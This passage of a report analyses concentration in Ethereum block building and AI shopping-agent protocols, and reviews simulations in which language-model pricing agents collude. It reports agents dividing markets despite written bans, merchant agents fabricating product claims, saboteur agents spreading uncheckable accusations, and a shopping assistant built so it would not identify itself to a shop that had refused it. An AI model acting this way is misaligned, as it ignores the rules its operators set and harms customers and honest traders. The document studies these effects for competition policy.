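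Based on Liu and colleagues' model, it could also create a new problem, because the proposer will be able to look at the early bids, show them to other builders and wait for better ones. If a builder bids 0.7 ether and the proposer shows this to a fast rival, the rival can bid 0.71 and start another round. Builders that expect this have a reason to hide what a block is worth to them. In one equilibrium, builders with less valuable blocks bid zero at first, while those with more valuable ones overpay to end the auction early. If every early bid is zero, the proposer waits, which increases the risk that the network rejects its block. Proposers can end up with less money than in a simple sealed auction, even though each decision to wait makes sense at the time.

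A proposer could avoid this loss if builders trusted it not to wait. Large staking companies deal with builders repeatedly, so they can earn that trust more easily than someone who only occasionally proposes a block. The new rule could therefore favour large validators, which the separation was supposed to prevent. Liu and colleagues suggest secure hardware that holds any proposer to a stated policy. In their small computed examples, this raises proposers' revenue by 25 to 27 per cent compared with the sealed auction.

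Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) simulated the new design in *Enshrined Proposer Builder Separation in the presence of Maximal Extractable Value* and found that profits became much more unequal. The Gini coefficient of profits, which is 0 when everyone earns the same and approaches 1 when one participant earns everything, rose from 0.17 to 0.84. But they compared the new design with a network in which validators build their own blocks, not with today's auctions through relays. The result therefore supports the view that separation concentrates profits, but it does not show that the upgrade will make the present market more unequal.

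A proposal called relay block merging would address private orders more directly. A relay would take transactions that only a losing builder had received and add them to the winning block if they did not conflict with it. Searchers could then use a small builder without missing the block, so they would have less reason to choose the largest builder.

No measurements of Glamsterdam's effect on the live market exist yet. It has run on the Sepolia test network since 6 October. Developers postponed its launch on a second test network, Hoodi, after finding that a change in transaction costs could make some existing programs vulnerable. The Ethereum Foundation (2026) now plans to launch it there on 15 December, and EconoTimes' *Ethereum's Glamsterdam Upgrade Set for Dec. 15 Hoodi Testnet Activation* (2026) reports that the date for the main network has not been set. The upgrade will change transaction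 costs and the auction at the same time, so either change could cause a later shift in builders' shares.

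## Protocol standards and the concentration of agent services

Anyone may build blocks on Ethereum, yet three builders produce nearly all of them. AI agents that shop and pay for people also depend on open protocols, so a few companies could come to run most of the agents, vouch for them or connect shops to them. The agent protocols are too new to have a record like Ethereum's, so most claims about their effect on competition are forecasts based on how the protocols work and on what happened to older internet standards such as email.

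### What each standard fixes

Without a shared protocol, an agent's developer has to write a separate connection for every shop or service. France's competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, describes the main protocols in its opinion on AI agents, *Avis n° 26-A-05 du 17 juillet 2026*.

| Protocol | What it standardises | Developer | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model Context Protocol (MCP) | An agent's access to outside tools and data | Anthropic | Over 10,000 active servers at the end of 2025 |
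| Agent2Agent (A2A) | Messages between agents | Google | Also used inside UCP |
| Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP) | Catalogues, orders and payment | OpenAI and Stripe | Launched September 2025, still in gradual rollout in July 2026 |
| Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) | Payments by agents | Google | Apparently one of the two most widely adopted, with MCP |
| Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) | What a shop offers and how an agent orders it | Google, with Shopify, Walmart and others | Launched January 2026, still in gradual rollout in July 2026 |

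With a protocol such as MCP, a service runs a server that lists its tools, and any agent that supports the protocol can use them. The French government's open-data site, for example, has a server with one tool that searches for datasets and another that fetches a dataset's description. The government saves work by maintaining this one server instead of a separate connection for ChatGPT, Claude and every other agent.

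The developers have given up control of their protocols to different degrees. Google handed A2A to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects, in June 2025, and Anthropic moved MCP to a new foundation within the Linux Foundation at the end of that year. UCP is steered by a Tech Council, which Google, Shopify, Etsy, Target and Wayfair founded and five more companies joined in April 2026, according to nocash.ro's *Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Salesforce, and Stripe Join the Universal Commerce Protocol* (2026). None of the ten is a small independent shop, although Shopify and Etsy serve many such shops. Stripe now helps steer UCP and is also a co-developer of its rival, ACP.

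Companies told the French authority that no standard had won general acceptance but that UCP was spreading quickly, though it started from a very small base. PPC Land's *France flags lock-in risk* reports that the software company Originality.ai scanned more than 3 million websites in May 2026 and found UCP on 26 of them. The scan counted sites, not sales, so a large retailer would count the same as a hobby shop. Sellers have reason to wait before adopting a standard. Walmart's early checkout inside ChatGPT, which used ACP, reportedly converted shoppers into buyers at about a third of the rate of ordinary links to Walmart's site.

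### One purchase, step by step

Suppose a user wants running shoes in size 42 for less than €100 and leaves the whole purchase to an agent. No service in France offered this in July 2026, but the protocols already show how it would work and where a shop or an agent could be excluded.

1. The user asks an agent. Often it is the one that came with the phone or the messaging app, such as Gemini on Android or Meta AI in WhatsApp. A default setting can therefore decide which company handles the purchase before any protocol comes into play.
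2. The agent looks for shops. Under UCP, a shop lists its services and payment methods in a file at a standard address on its own website. It needs nobody's permission to publish the file, but the agent's developer decides whether the agent will look for it. Under ACP, a shop has to apply to join a programme and then send regular updates of its catalogue.
3. The agent compares shoes. It can filter by size, price or delivery date only if the shop supplies these details in a form that software can read. A person might spot the size in a photo, but to an agent a page tends to be either usable or invisible. The developer also sets how many offers the user sees, typically three or a few more.
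4. The shop checks the agent. It needs to tell a customer's agent from a malicious bot, and Visa introduced its Trusted Agent Protocol in November 2025 for this purpose. An honest agent without recognised credentials may fail the check.
5. The shop checks the user's permission and takes payment. The user may have agreed to the purchase days earlier, so the shop has to know that the permission is still valid. AP2 records it in a digitally signed "mandate". In ChatGPT's checkout, Stripe handles the payment and the merchant remains the seller, according to Dataiads' *Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP)*.
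6. The shop delivers the shoes and deals with any return. The agent may later order another pair by itself.

Who is liable in the fifth step affects which agents pass the check in the fourth. Suppose the shop buys the shoes for €90, sells them for €100, and recovers neither the shoes nor the payment when an order turns out to be unauthorised. It then needs the profit from nine good orders to cover the loss from one bad one. The shop therefore has a strong reason to accept only agents that a large company vouches for, even if most unknown agents are honest. If the agent's developer or the card network covered the loss, the shop could be less selective.

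The sixth step can protect a seller that has already won a customer. Companies warned the French authority that an agent might renew a purchase without checking whether a better or cheaper product had appeared. If 60 per cent of customers renew automatically, a newcomer can compete for only the other 40 per cent, however good its product is. An agent that compared offers again before each renewal would remove this advantage, but an open protocol would allow agents to work either way.

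### How an open standard can still concentrate a market

Network effects, in which a product becomes more useful as more people use it, are the best-known route to consolidation. Suppose that supporting a protocol costs a shop €1,000 a year, and each customer it reaches through an agent brings in €5. Agent A has 600 of the shop's potential customers and agent B has 150. If the two agents use incompatible protocols, supporting A's earns the shop €3,000 − €1,000 = €2,000, while supporting B's loses it €1,000 − €750 = €250. The shop therefore supports only A's, so B's users find fewer shops and some of them switch to A.

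If A and B share a protocol, the shop pays €1,000 once and earns €3,750 − €1,000 = €2,750. B's users can then reach every shop that A's users can. In this example, incompatibility causes the consolidation, so a common standard prevents it. UCP and ACP are still separate standards, so the risk remains.

Other network effects remain under a common standard. The French authority expects advertising to create one, because an agent with more users attracts more advertisers, whose spending funds a better or cheaper service that attracts more users. OpenAI has been testing advertisements in ChatGPT since early 2026.

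The cost of complying with a standard can also favour large firms. If maintaining the catalogue feed, identity checks and security updates costs €5,000 a year, a shop with annual sales of €100,000 spends 5 per cent of its sales on compliance, while a shop with sales of €100 million spends 0.005 per cent. The small shop can avoid most of this cost by using an intermediary. Shopify, for instance, lets ChatGPT find the products of all eligible merchants in its catalogue without further work by the merchants. This keeps small shops in the market but makes them depend on Shopify and the agents it deals with.

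According to an EY study cited in the opinion and reported by PPC Land, the average cost of running an agent on a complex task with many steps is $1.20 in 2026. An agent that took a 2 per cent commission on a $40 order would earn 80 cents and lose money on such a task. A company with income from subscriptions, advertising or cloud services can absorb these losses while it builds a user base, but a new company that sells only an agent may not be able to.

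Trusted registries, the lists of agents or shops that others accept as genuine, could also lead to concentration. Shops would rather rely on a list that somebody else maintains than check each agent themselves. An agent benefits from being on the list that most shops use, and a shop benefits from using the list with the most agents, so one or two lists could come to dominate. Their operators could then keep out a rival by refusing or delaying its approval. Visa, Mastercard and American Express have all launched systems for payments by agents within about the past 13 months, and there is no evidence so far that any of them has used its system in this way.

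The agent may matter most, because it chooses among the shops that the protocol makes available. It also learns its user's preferences and collects permissions for the user's accounts, which makes it hard to replace. If a rival agent would save the user €3 a month, but setting it up would involve time and mistakes worth €60, the user would need 20 months to break even. A right to transfer preferences and permissions could cut this to a month or two. The shopping protocols standardise the link between agents and shops, but a user's ability to switch depends on how easily preferences and permissions move between agents.

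### The precedent of email

Email has used an open protocol, SMTP, since the early 1980s. Any server can send a message to any other, and a new provider needs no company's approval. Even so, *Who's Got Your Mail?* (2021), a large study of which companies handle email for internet domains, found that a handful of providers dominated and that their role grew over the four years studied.

RFC 9518, *Centralization, Decentralization, and Internet Standards* (2023), by Mark Nottingham, helps explain how services become concentrated. It was published in the series that includes internet standards, but it gives Nottingham's own analysis, not the agreed view of a standards body. SMTP, the email protocol, allows people to run their own mail servers or have somebody else do it. As spam grew, the defences against it became more complex, and running a server became much harder. Many organisations therefore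 handed the work to specialists, which contributed to concentration even though the protocol stayed open.

Large providers can also add their own conditions. Since February 2024, Google has required anyone who sends about 5,000 or more messages a day to Gmail users to authenticate them with three techniques. All three are open standards, but Google made them a condition for reaching its users. Identity checks for agents could develop in the same way. They would start as a defence against fraud, become harder to pass as fraudsters adapt, and eventually be handled by a few specialists.

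Nottingham argues that standards cannot prevent centralisation by themselves, because companies can ignore them and much of the pressure to centralise is economic. They can still replace proprietary functions with open ones, limit the power that a protocol gives to intermediaries, and make it easier to switch providers. For example, an organisation that owns its domain name can change email providers and keep its addresses, while a person with a Gmail address cannot take it to another provider.

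The comparison with email has limits. A mail provider delivers messages that people have chosen to send, whereas a buying agent helps decide which shop gets the order, so control of a popular agent could be worth more than control of a popular mail service. But email became concentrated over decades, and the agent protocols are at most about two years old, so their developers still have time to build in portability.

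### Why shared standards may help small firms

If 10 agents each need their own connection to each of 1,000 shops, companies have to build 10 × 1,000 = 10,000 connections. With a common protocol, each agent and each shop adapts its software once, for a total of 1,010 adaptations. Adding an eleventh agent then takes one more adaptation instead of 1,000 more connections, and a new shop can reach every agent from its first day.

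The Autorité de la concurrence accepts much of this argument. It expects open protocols to lower costs for small shops and free them from relying on one large platform. Developers can also enter the market for agents without training a model, because they can rent one or use one whose weights are public. Many users already use several agents, which makes it harder for any one agent to lock them in.

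One agent developer told the authority that agents give merchants a degree of equal opportunity, since a small shop can appear as prominently as a large one if its product fits the request. The developer has an obvious interest in this claim, which holds only if agents compare offers properly. Agents in Bansal and colleagues' simulated market often failed to do so.

The arguments for and against open standards can both be right because they concern different parts of the market. For example, a thousand shops might be able to sell through agents, up from a hundred, while three companies run all the agents. Sales would spread over more sellers, but each agent company would control access to about a third of the customers. A shop that refused to pay one company's commission could still use the protocol but might lose that company's customers, unless those customers also used another agent.

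### What the available figures measure

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together held more than 84 per cent of the world market for AI agents in May 2026, according to figures from the data company Sensor Tower cited by the French authority. The effective number of agent suppliers depends on how the three companies split that share, which the combined figure does not show. If each had 28 per cent, the effective number would be at most 1/(3 × 0.28²) = 4.3. If one had 60 per cent and the other two 12 per cent each, it would be at most 2.6.

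The Autorité de la concurrence uses "agent" broadly, to include chatbots that only answer questions. The 84 per cent figure therefore describes the companies best placed to offer buying agents, not their shares of purchases. Purchases through agents are still few. Less than 5 per cent of traffic to French online shops comes from AI agents, and the authority's *AI agents* gives a forecast of 20 to 25 per cent by 2030.

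Figures for the protocols mostly measure adoption. Anthropic's count of more than 10,000 active MCP servers does not show whether agents use them evenly or send most requests to a few dozen. Nobody seems to have published market shares for tool servers or for the registries that list them, and the card networks' agent systems are too recent for a useful comparison.

The French authority measured where agents look for information. Between 20 and 30 May 2026, it put 350 shopping questions and 200 follow-up questions to ChatGPT and Gemini through their developer interfaces. The questions covered electronics, household appliances, hotels and transport. The ten most visited websites received 24 per cent of all visits, so the agents, taken together, drew on many sources.

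Sources were far more concentrated at some stages of a purchase. When the authority asked for specific offers and prices, Gemini consulted the price-comparison site Idealo for 87 per cent of its answers. ChatGPT consulted the discussion site Reddit for 87 per cent of the questions about what to buy but cited it in only 1 per cent of its answers, so users could not have told from the citations how often it was used. The range of sources also varied by topic. ChatGPT cited 42 different sites for 100 questions on transport and 152 for 50 questions on hotels.

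The authority presents the experiment as an illustration without statistical significance. It covers two agents over eleven days and measures website visits rather than sales. It still shows that researchers can measure concentration without the companies' internal data. Repeating it after a new protocol is widely adopted would allow a before-and-after comparison.

### The French opinion and an advocate's view

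The French authority opened the inquiry on its own initiative in January 2026 and received about 40 contributions. The resulting opinion is advisory and accuses no company of breaking the law. Its central finding is that entering the market for agents is easier than growing in it. A new developer can rent a model but cannot easily reach users who already have an assistant in their phone or office software, and it lacks the usage data that established companies collect.

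Most of the companies that responded feared that one dominant firm, or a small group that includes one, could gain control of a protocol and impose its conditions on everyone else. The authority adds that large companies have more money and staff to help write standards, while newcomers have to comply with standards they didn't help write. It recommends that companies develop the standards for agentic commerce openly and collaboratively, keep them interoperable, and let users move their data from one agent to another.

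Much of this evidence consists of statements by companies with something to gain or lose. Shops fear losing contact with their customers, and agent developers want access to shops. Many of them agree that capture is a danger, and this carries some weight because they include firms with opposing interests. But the opinion documents no case in which a company has captured one of these protocols.

The respondents also raised algorithmic collusion. If only a few different agents set prices for shops, or negotiate for both buyers and sellers, they might learn to keep prices high. The authority considers this unlikely for now, because agents do not yet negotiate prices or represent their users independently.

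The Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, is more pessimistic in its report *New Gateway, Same Gatekeepers*. Colville, who presented the report's argument in November, expects Google, Microsoft and Meta to use their existing products to push their own agents. Colville lists 29 Google products and 18 Microsoft ones, from operating systems to calendars, and argues that many of them share data with their maker's assistant or steer users towards its other services.

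The list shows that these companies have the means to favour their own agents, but not that doing so wins the market. OpenAI and Anthropic are among the three leaders, and neither had an operating system or an office suite to build on. The French authority makes this point too, although it regards access to users as the main obstacle for later entrants. ChatGPT may have succeeded because it came early, and a company starting now will not have that advantage.

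### Can a shop turn an agent away?

A shop can refuse to serve an agent that follows every protocol. The most important legal case so far began in November 2025, when Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI company whose Comet browser includes a shopping assistant. Amazon had told Perplexity before Comet's release that it would not authorise the assistant. Perplexity then declined to use an identifier that would have let Amazon recognise and block the assistant, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026).

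Amazon relied on US and Californian laws against computer hacking. A district court ordered Perplexity in March 2026 to stop, but the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit lifted the order on 4 August. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the outcome depended on how Comet works. Comet takes screenshots on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity, which sends back instructions, so only the user's computer communicates with Amazon. The court therefore found that it was probably the user, not Perplexity, who had accessed Amazon's systems.

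An agent that runs on its developer's servers and contacts the shop directly might not get the same protection. The ruling gives developers a reason to route purchases through the customer's computer, even when another design would work better. Legislators are very unlikely to have intended a law against hacking to influence the design of shopping assistants.

The judges were also unconvinced by Amazon's evidence of harm, including its argument that the assistant might not choose the best price or product. They wrote that a ban "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology" (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban*, 2026). Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, but the ruling stayed in place on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

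Amazon then changed its legal argument, filing an amended complaint on 21 September that relies on contract law, a question the Ninth Circuit had left open. The evening before, it had begun blocking Meta's Muse assistant, after Meta refused to remove Amazon from it. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Muse users who tried to shop on Amazon saw a message saying that an unauthorised agent violated the Conditions of Use they had accepted. The appeal ruling had only denied Amazon one legal means of keeping Perplexity out, and had not ordered it to admit any agent.

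Amazon compares agents to food-delivery apps, which it says should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. It objects that Muse, Meta's assistant, does not identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta says Muse cannot see passwords. Perplexity accuses Amazon of protecting its advertising revenue, since an agent that goes straight to a product may skip the sponsored ones. Amazon and Meta had both joined UCP's Tech Council five months before Amazon blocked Muse, so companies can evidently agree on how agents and shops should communicate without agreeing to let each other's agents in.

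These disputes could also undermine the protocols for identifying agents. If shops block every outside agent that identifies itself, agents have a reason to stay hidden. A shop then cannot tell a customer's assistant from a program that copies its catalogue, so it has a reason to block any agent it detects. Neither side gains by changing its behaviour alone, although both might prefer a market in which honest agents identify themselves and shops admit them. Perplexity's refusal to use an identifier fits this pattern, but one case does not show that the pattern is common.

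In Europe, the main dispute is over agents' access to users rather than to shops. In October 2025 Meta introduced terms that barred rival AI assistants from WhatsApp's interface for businesses, with full effect from January 2026. Italy's competition authority ordered Meta in December to suspend the terms. Meta later replaced the ban with fees, but the European Commission found in April that the fees had the same practical effect, PPC Land reports. On 9 June the Commission ordered Meta to restore free access for rival assistants, at least until its investigation ends.

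## Bans, sanctions and redesigned rules

The European Commission could order Meta to let rival assistants back into WhatsApp because Meta alone had written the terms that kept them out. A bad equilibrium among many sellers is harder to end because no seller gains by changing its behaviour on its own. A remedy has to change what the sellers earn or what they can do. A written ban changes neither, so it works only on agents that obey it because it is a rule.

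### A written ban in a Cournot market

*Institutional AI*, from January 2026, compares a ban with and without penalties in a Cournot market, where firms choose how much to produce instead of what to charge, and the price falls as their total output rises. The study builds on a 2024 experiment by Lin and colleagues in which two firms can each make two products. The price of each product is 100 − Q/2, where Q is the total quantity on sale. Firm 1's unit costs are 40 for the first product and 50 for the second, and firm 2's are the reverse.

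If the firms compete, each makes about 47 units of the product it can make more cheaply and 27 of the other. Both products sell for 63.3, and each firm earns 1,444 a round. If each firm makes only the product it can make more cheaply, it has that market to itself, sells 60 units at 70 and earns 1,800 a round. Economists call this market division. The firms can reach it without exchanging a message if each makes less of the product that the other makes more cheaply.

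In *Institutional AI*, language models ran the firms. The study paired GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash with copies of themselves and with each other, making six pairings. Each pairing ran 15 times under each of three regimes, or 90 runs per regime. In the first regime, the agents only had to maximise profit. In the second, their prompt also prohibited collusion and market division, with no penalty attached.

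In the third, a program enforced a "governance graph", a public list of the states a firm could be in (such as active, warned, fined or suspended) and the events that moved it from one to another. When a firm's output suggested market division, the program first warned it, then fined it 35 per cent of the round's profit, and later 75 or 100 per cent. A firm that kept offending could lose access to the market for a few rounds, and one that stopped could regain good standing. Each firm read a notice of its status every round.

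| Regime | Runs with severe collusion | Runs with strong or severe collusion |
|---|---|---|
| No governance | 50.0% | 71.1% |
| Written ban | 44.4% | 68.9% |
| Governance graph | 5.6% | 24.4% |

A run counts as severe if, for example, the Herfindahl index is more than 80 per cent above its competitive level. With the costs above, competition gives an index of 0.54 and complete division gives 1, which is 86 per cent higher.

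The ban's estimated effect was 5.6 percentage points, give or take about 15, so the ban may have helped a little or not at all. Under the ban, average collusion on the study's scale from 0 to 4 fell from 3.20 to 2.40 when two Grok agents competed but rose from 2.93 to 3.60 with two GPT-5 Mini agents.

The penalties worked by making it unprofitable for firms to divide the market. Dividing it raises a firm's profit by 356 a round, and the lowest fine on a profit of 1,800 is 630. A firm loses money by dividing the market if it expects a fine in at least 56 per cent of rounds, or 26 per cent at the second level of fines. The program had to act in 81 of the 90 runs, issuing 427 fines and 12 suspensions, so reading the rule was not usually enough to make the agents comply.

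This is good evidence that penalties change what these agents do, but weaker evidence that customers benefit. The program fines firms for concentration and specialisation, and the study measures success by the same two things. If two firms kept prices high in another way, the study would still count that as a success. Total profits fell by 16 per cent, but the fines account for part of that fall.

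### Damages that grow with the overcharge

The September 2026 study *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* tested remedies in the pricing market that Fish and colleagues had used. Two copies of DeepSeek-V3.1 set prices for 300 periods under one of the two prompts from that earlier work, one stressing profit and the other encouraging aggressive experiments. Each figure in the table is the average price index over the last 50 periods, based on seven runs.

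| Remedy | Profit prompt | Aggressive prompt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.57 | −0.17 |
| Warning in the prompt that the market is monitored | 0.24 | −0.04 |
| Damages deducted from profit | 0.08 | −0.09 |
| A third seller with random prices | −0.37 | −0.57 |

The damages follow Joseph Harrington's 2005 model of cartels. In that model, a fixed fine does not lower the price that an established cartel eventually charges, because the fine is the same at every price. Damages that grow with the overcharge give the cartel a reason to charge less. In the simulation, each seller's overcharges add up over time, and the chance of detection rises with the market price. The regulator multiplies the seller's accumulated overcharges by the chance of detection and subtracts the result from the seller's profit.

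Nobody told the agents about this formula. They saw only that high prices earned less than before, and their written plans showed no clear sign that they suspected a regulator. Under the profit prompt, damages averaging less than 5 per cent of gross profit brought prices close to the competitive level.

The warning seems to have worked better here than the written ban did in the Cournot market, but seven runs of a single model are too few to be sure. The damages formula also uses the exact competitive and monopoly prices, which real regulators don't know, and a regulator that mistook the current high price for the competitive one would penalise nobody.

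The third seller drew its prices at random around the old competitive level of 1.47. The index in that row uses a lower competitive price of 1.38 to account for the extra seller, and the other two sellers priced below 1.38. Some of the effect is ordinary competition for customers. A regulator copying this remedy would have to run a business or pay someone else to do so.

### When the problem is cheating

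Markets can also fail because agents cooperate too little. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) simulated a barter market with 18 agents running on DeepSeek-V3. Each agent can make one of three goods at a cost of 1 per unit and gains 3 from each unit it consumes of the other two. It can also accept a partner's goods and deliver nothing in return. The prompt tells agents that they have no loyalty to others and no obligation to cooperate.

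All the agents could send messages. The researchers then added one formal mechanism at a time and ran each version once, for 200 rounds. After round 50 they began adding programs that always cheat, which made up 16 of the 34 traders by the end. The table shows the honest agents' average total gain.

| Mechanism | Rounds 1–50, no cheating programs | All 200 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Mediator that completes both sides of a trade | 359 | 1,556 |
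| Freedom to drop and add trading partners | 339 | 1,352 |
| Program that warns, fines and suspends | 318 | 1,288 |
| Messages only | 318 | 1,209 |
| Contracts with a penalty for breach | 271 | 1,130 |
| Public reputation scores | 283 | 1,105 |
| Complaints to a judge, for a fee | 206 | 852 |
| Paying 1 to cost another agent 3 | 189 | 685 |

The mediator did best because it removes the opportunity to cheat. If both traders hand it a deal, it delivers both sets of goods at no charge. Contracts only punish cheating afterwards, and they were cumbersome. Agents completed 2,717 trades with contracts, compared with 12,563 when they could only send messages, and they broke 21 per cent of the contracts that came due.

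Ng and Shen attribute the last row to free riding, in which each agent leaves others to pay for punishing cheats, but this does not fit the figures well. If nobody had paid to punish, the market should have resembled the one with messages only. Instead, agents gained 41 per cent less in the first 50 rounds, before any cheating programs had arrived. They may have wasted their gains on punishing one another, or traded less for fear of being punished.

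The middle of this ranking is unreliable because it rests on single runs. When the researchers replaced the fixed cheats with language models told to sabotage the mediated market, the first version of the attack raised honest agents' gains by 14 per cent. The sixth and most damaging version lowered them by 13 per cent. In that version, the saboteurs cited real trades and added claims that nobody could check, such as saying that a partner was keeping its best offers for someone else.

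Binding contracts and the power to exclude defectors help honest traders keep their promises, but they would help a cartel enforce its agreements just as well, so designers should be careful when applying them to a pricing market.

How well reputation deters lying depends on whether agents connect a penalty with its cause. In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026), language models acting as merchants made up product claims freely when lying carried no penalty, and did so much less once it reduced their sales. Merchants told about this penalty in their prompt changed their behavior only if they were also prompted to reflect on the loss after it happened.

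### Price crashes and fake sellers

*Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026) studies prices that fall too far. Five firms sell the same product, which costs them 1 per unit. Customers compare a few randomly chosen firms and buy from the cheapest. Each firm also pays overheads of 2 a day and leaves the market for good when its cash runs out. Language models set the prices and order the stock for 365 days. Each setting was run three times.

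When customers compared three firms, 87 per cent of the firms run by Gemini 3 Flash went bankrupt, as did 67 per cent of those run by GPT 5.4. Prices ended at about three and a half times unit cost because the few survivors had little competition left. No firm run by Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed, and the price in that case was 1.94.

When customers could compare all five firms, more than 65 per cent of firms failed whichever model was used, even if all five had instructions never to sell below cost. In such a market, the cheapest firm takes every sale, and a firm charging slightly more sells nothing but still pays its overheads. Helping customers compare prices can therefore lead to consolidation, and then to higher prices.

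The researchers propose a "stabilizing firm", which is instructed to hold its price when rivals cut theirs. They also trained a small model to play this role. With the stabilizing firm in the market, the survival rate of ordinary competing firms rose from zero to 68 per cent, and prices settled near 2. It is less clear whether that is a good price. If 30 customers a day each buy one unit and spread evenly over five firms, each firm sells 6 units and covers its overheads at a price of 1.33, leaving aside a tax on cash.

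The researchers rank models by a score that rewards stable prices, surviving firms, profits and resistance to fraud. The score has no term for what customers pay, so a stable cartel would do well on it. A market operator that trained agents to maximise such a score could cause the collusion that competition authorities try to prevent.

In a second market, one cheat runs several of the twelve seller accounts and advertises poor cars as good ones. The cheat replaces any account whose rating falls below 0.3 with a new one, which starts at 0.8. With nine fake accounts, the cheat took 10 to 17 per cent of revenue. Honest sellers suffered too, because wary buyers made about 6 purchases per round instead of 10. Telling buyers to check prices and ratings against the description reduced the cheat's share by roughly 30 per cent when there were six fake accounts.

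### What carries over from human cartels

Leniency programmes are designed to destroy the trust that a human cartel depends on, by waiving the fine for the first firm to confess. Suppose each of two firms would owe a fine of 100, and investigators have a 20 per cent chance of finding the cartel by themselves. Staying silent costs a firm 20 on average if the other also stays silent, but 100 if the other confesses first. When the European Commission fined truck makers €2.93 billion in 2016, MAN avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion because it had revealed the cartel.

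*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) examines which anti-collusion tools would work on AI agents. Leniency, which rewards colluders who confess, transfers badly because an agent that learned to charge high prices by trial and error has no secret to confess and may have no internal notion of having colluded. Agents might also file false reports, or take turns colluding and confessing to collect the rewards.

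When an AI agent sets prices, the people who work with it can still confess to misconduct. Daniel Glad, the acting head of criminal antitrust enforcement at the US Justice Department, said in September that pricing software involves engineers, data scientists, salespeople and suppliers, which widens the pool of people who could report misconduct, according to Morrison Foerster's *Quarterly Cartel Catch-Up* (2026).

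Punishment has a similar limit. An Australian court banned the former chief executives of two waste companies from managing corporations for five years, but an agent has no career to lose. Its owner does and can also be fined, but a fine changes the agent's behaviour only if somebody retrains the agent, replaces it or subtracts the fine from the profit it tries to maximise. Penalties in the simulations above reduced the agent's own profit almost immediately, whereas real cartel fines often come years later. An owner can also replace a sanctioned agent with a slightly altered copy, so penalties should apply to the owner rather than the software.

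Monitoring becomes easier in some ways, because a marketplace can record every price and message, but the records are hard to interpret. Two sellers that use the same model may move their prices together because they reason alike, without either responding to the other.

Market design transfers best to AI agents because it does not rely on fear or guilt. In two earlier cases, it changed companies' behavior without requiring them to admit wrongdoing. The European Commission found that container shipping companies were announcing price increases in advance, much as US airlines had done, and got them to stop publishing non-binding intentions. In France, three mobile operators avoided offering low-cost plans until a fourth company, Free Mobile, entered in 2012, and then launched low-cost brands of their own.

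Banerjee (2023) proposes a form of leniency in which the operator guarantees the revenue of the first seller to cut its price, but pays only if the others retaliate. Since retaliation no longer hurts the first seller to cut, each seller has a reason to go first, and in theory the operator never has to pay. The dynamic version of price-directed prominence protects price-cutters for the same reason. An operator can apply either rule without evidence of intent, but both target prices sustained by the threat of punishment, not fixed markups.

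### Why competition law looks for an agreement

Competing firms and tacitly colluding firms both watch and respond to their rivals' prices. A court cannot easily order a seller to ignore its rivals, or to charge less than it finds profitable. An agreement is easier to forbid because it is a separate act that a firm can avoid. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act therefore prohibits agreements that restrain trade, but not high prices as such.

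A ban on agreements leaves out most of the behaviour in the pricing simulations, because even Q-learners that punish price cuts have not made an agreement. Harrington proposed in 2018 that the law should instead prohibit certain pricing algorithms according to how they respond to rivals. Tran and Yu's enforcement audit suggests how an investigator could test those responses, but no court appears to have used such a test.

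Recent US cases concern sellers that share a software supplier. On 29 July 2026 the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, revived a lawsuit by hotel guests in Atlantic City. They allege that competing casino hotels gave one supplier current private data on prices and occupancy, knew the others did the same, and usually followed its recommendations. Arnold & Porter's *Leaving Las Vegas* (2026) notes that no federal appeals court had previously let such a claim past a motion to dismiss. A year earlier, the Ninth Circuit had upheld the dismissal of a similar case about Las Vegas hotels.

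Holland & Knight (2026) describe an emerging consensus that a claim can proceed if competitors contributed confidential information that the software pooled to recommend prices, and fails otherwise. The Third Circuit ruled only that the guests' allegations were sufficient, so the guests still have to prove them.

The same reasoning could apply to language models. According to Hogan Lovells' *DOJ antitrust official lays out criminal enforcement playbook for algorithmic pricing cases*, Glad said that prosecutors could prove a "meeting of the minds" if a pricing model was trained on confidential data and the competitors using it knew this. A&O Shearman's *US DOJ signals criminal risk for AI-powered pricing tools* cautions that courts have not yet tested criminal law on pricing algorithms.

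California has gone further, and since 1 January 2026 its antitrust law has specifically covered "common pricing algorithms". Greenberg Traurig's *Algorithmic Pricing Under Fire* defines these as tools that two or more people use and that draw on competitor data to influence prices. A language model might meet that definition if two sellers both give it their rivals' public prices. But using such a tool is illegal only as part of an agreement or conspiracy, or if somebody coerces another person into adopting its prices. The law also makes it easier for plaintiffs to get a conspiracy claim past the first stage of a lawsuit.

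In Congress, the Preventing Algorithmic Collusion Act would prohibit pricing algorithms that can facilitate collusion by using competitors' private data, and would give enforcers a tool to audit algorithms. Senator Amy Klobuchar's office argues in *Klobuchar, Colleagues Introduce Antitrust Legislation to Take on Algorithmic Price Fixing* that current law may be insufficient when competitors delegate pricing to an algorithm without agreeing to fix prices. Nine Democratic senators back the bill, which went to the Judiciary Committee in January 2025. LegiScan's *Preventing Algorithmic Collusion Act of 2025* (2025) lists no later action. A ban on using private data would not affect agents like those of Fish and colleagues, which saw only each other's public prices.

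EU and UK law prohibit "concerted practices" as well as agreements. Firms engage in a concerted practice when they knowingly cooperate without a formal deal, but they may still adapt independently to what rivals do. In the Eturas case of 2016, a shared booking system sent travel agencies a message announcing a cap on discounts. The EU's Court of Justice held that a court could presume that agencies took part in a concerted practice if they knew of the message and did not distance themselves from it. Two algorithms that separately learn to keep prices high would probably fall outside the prohibition.

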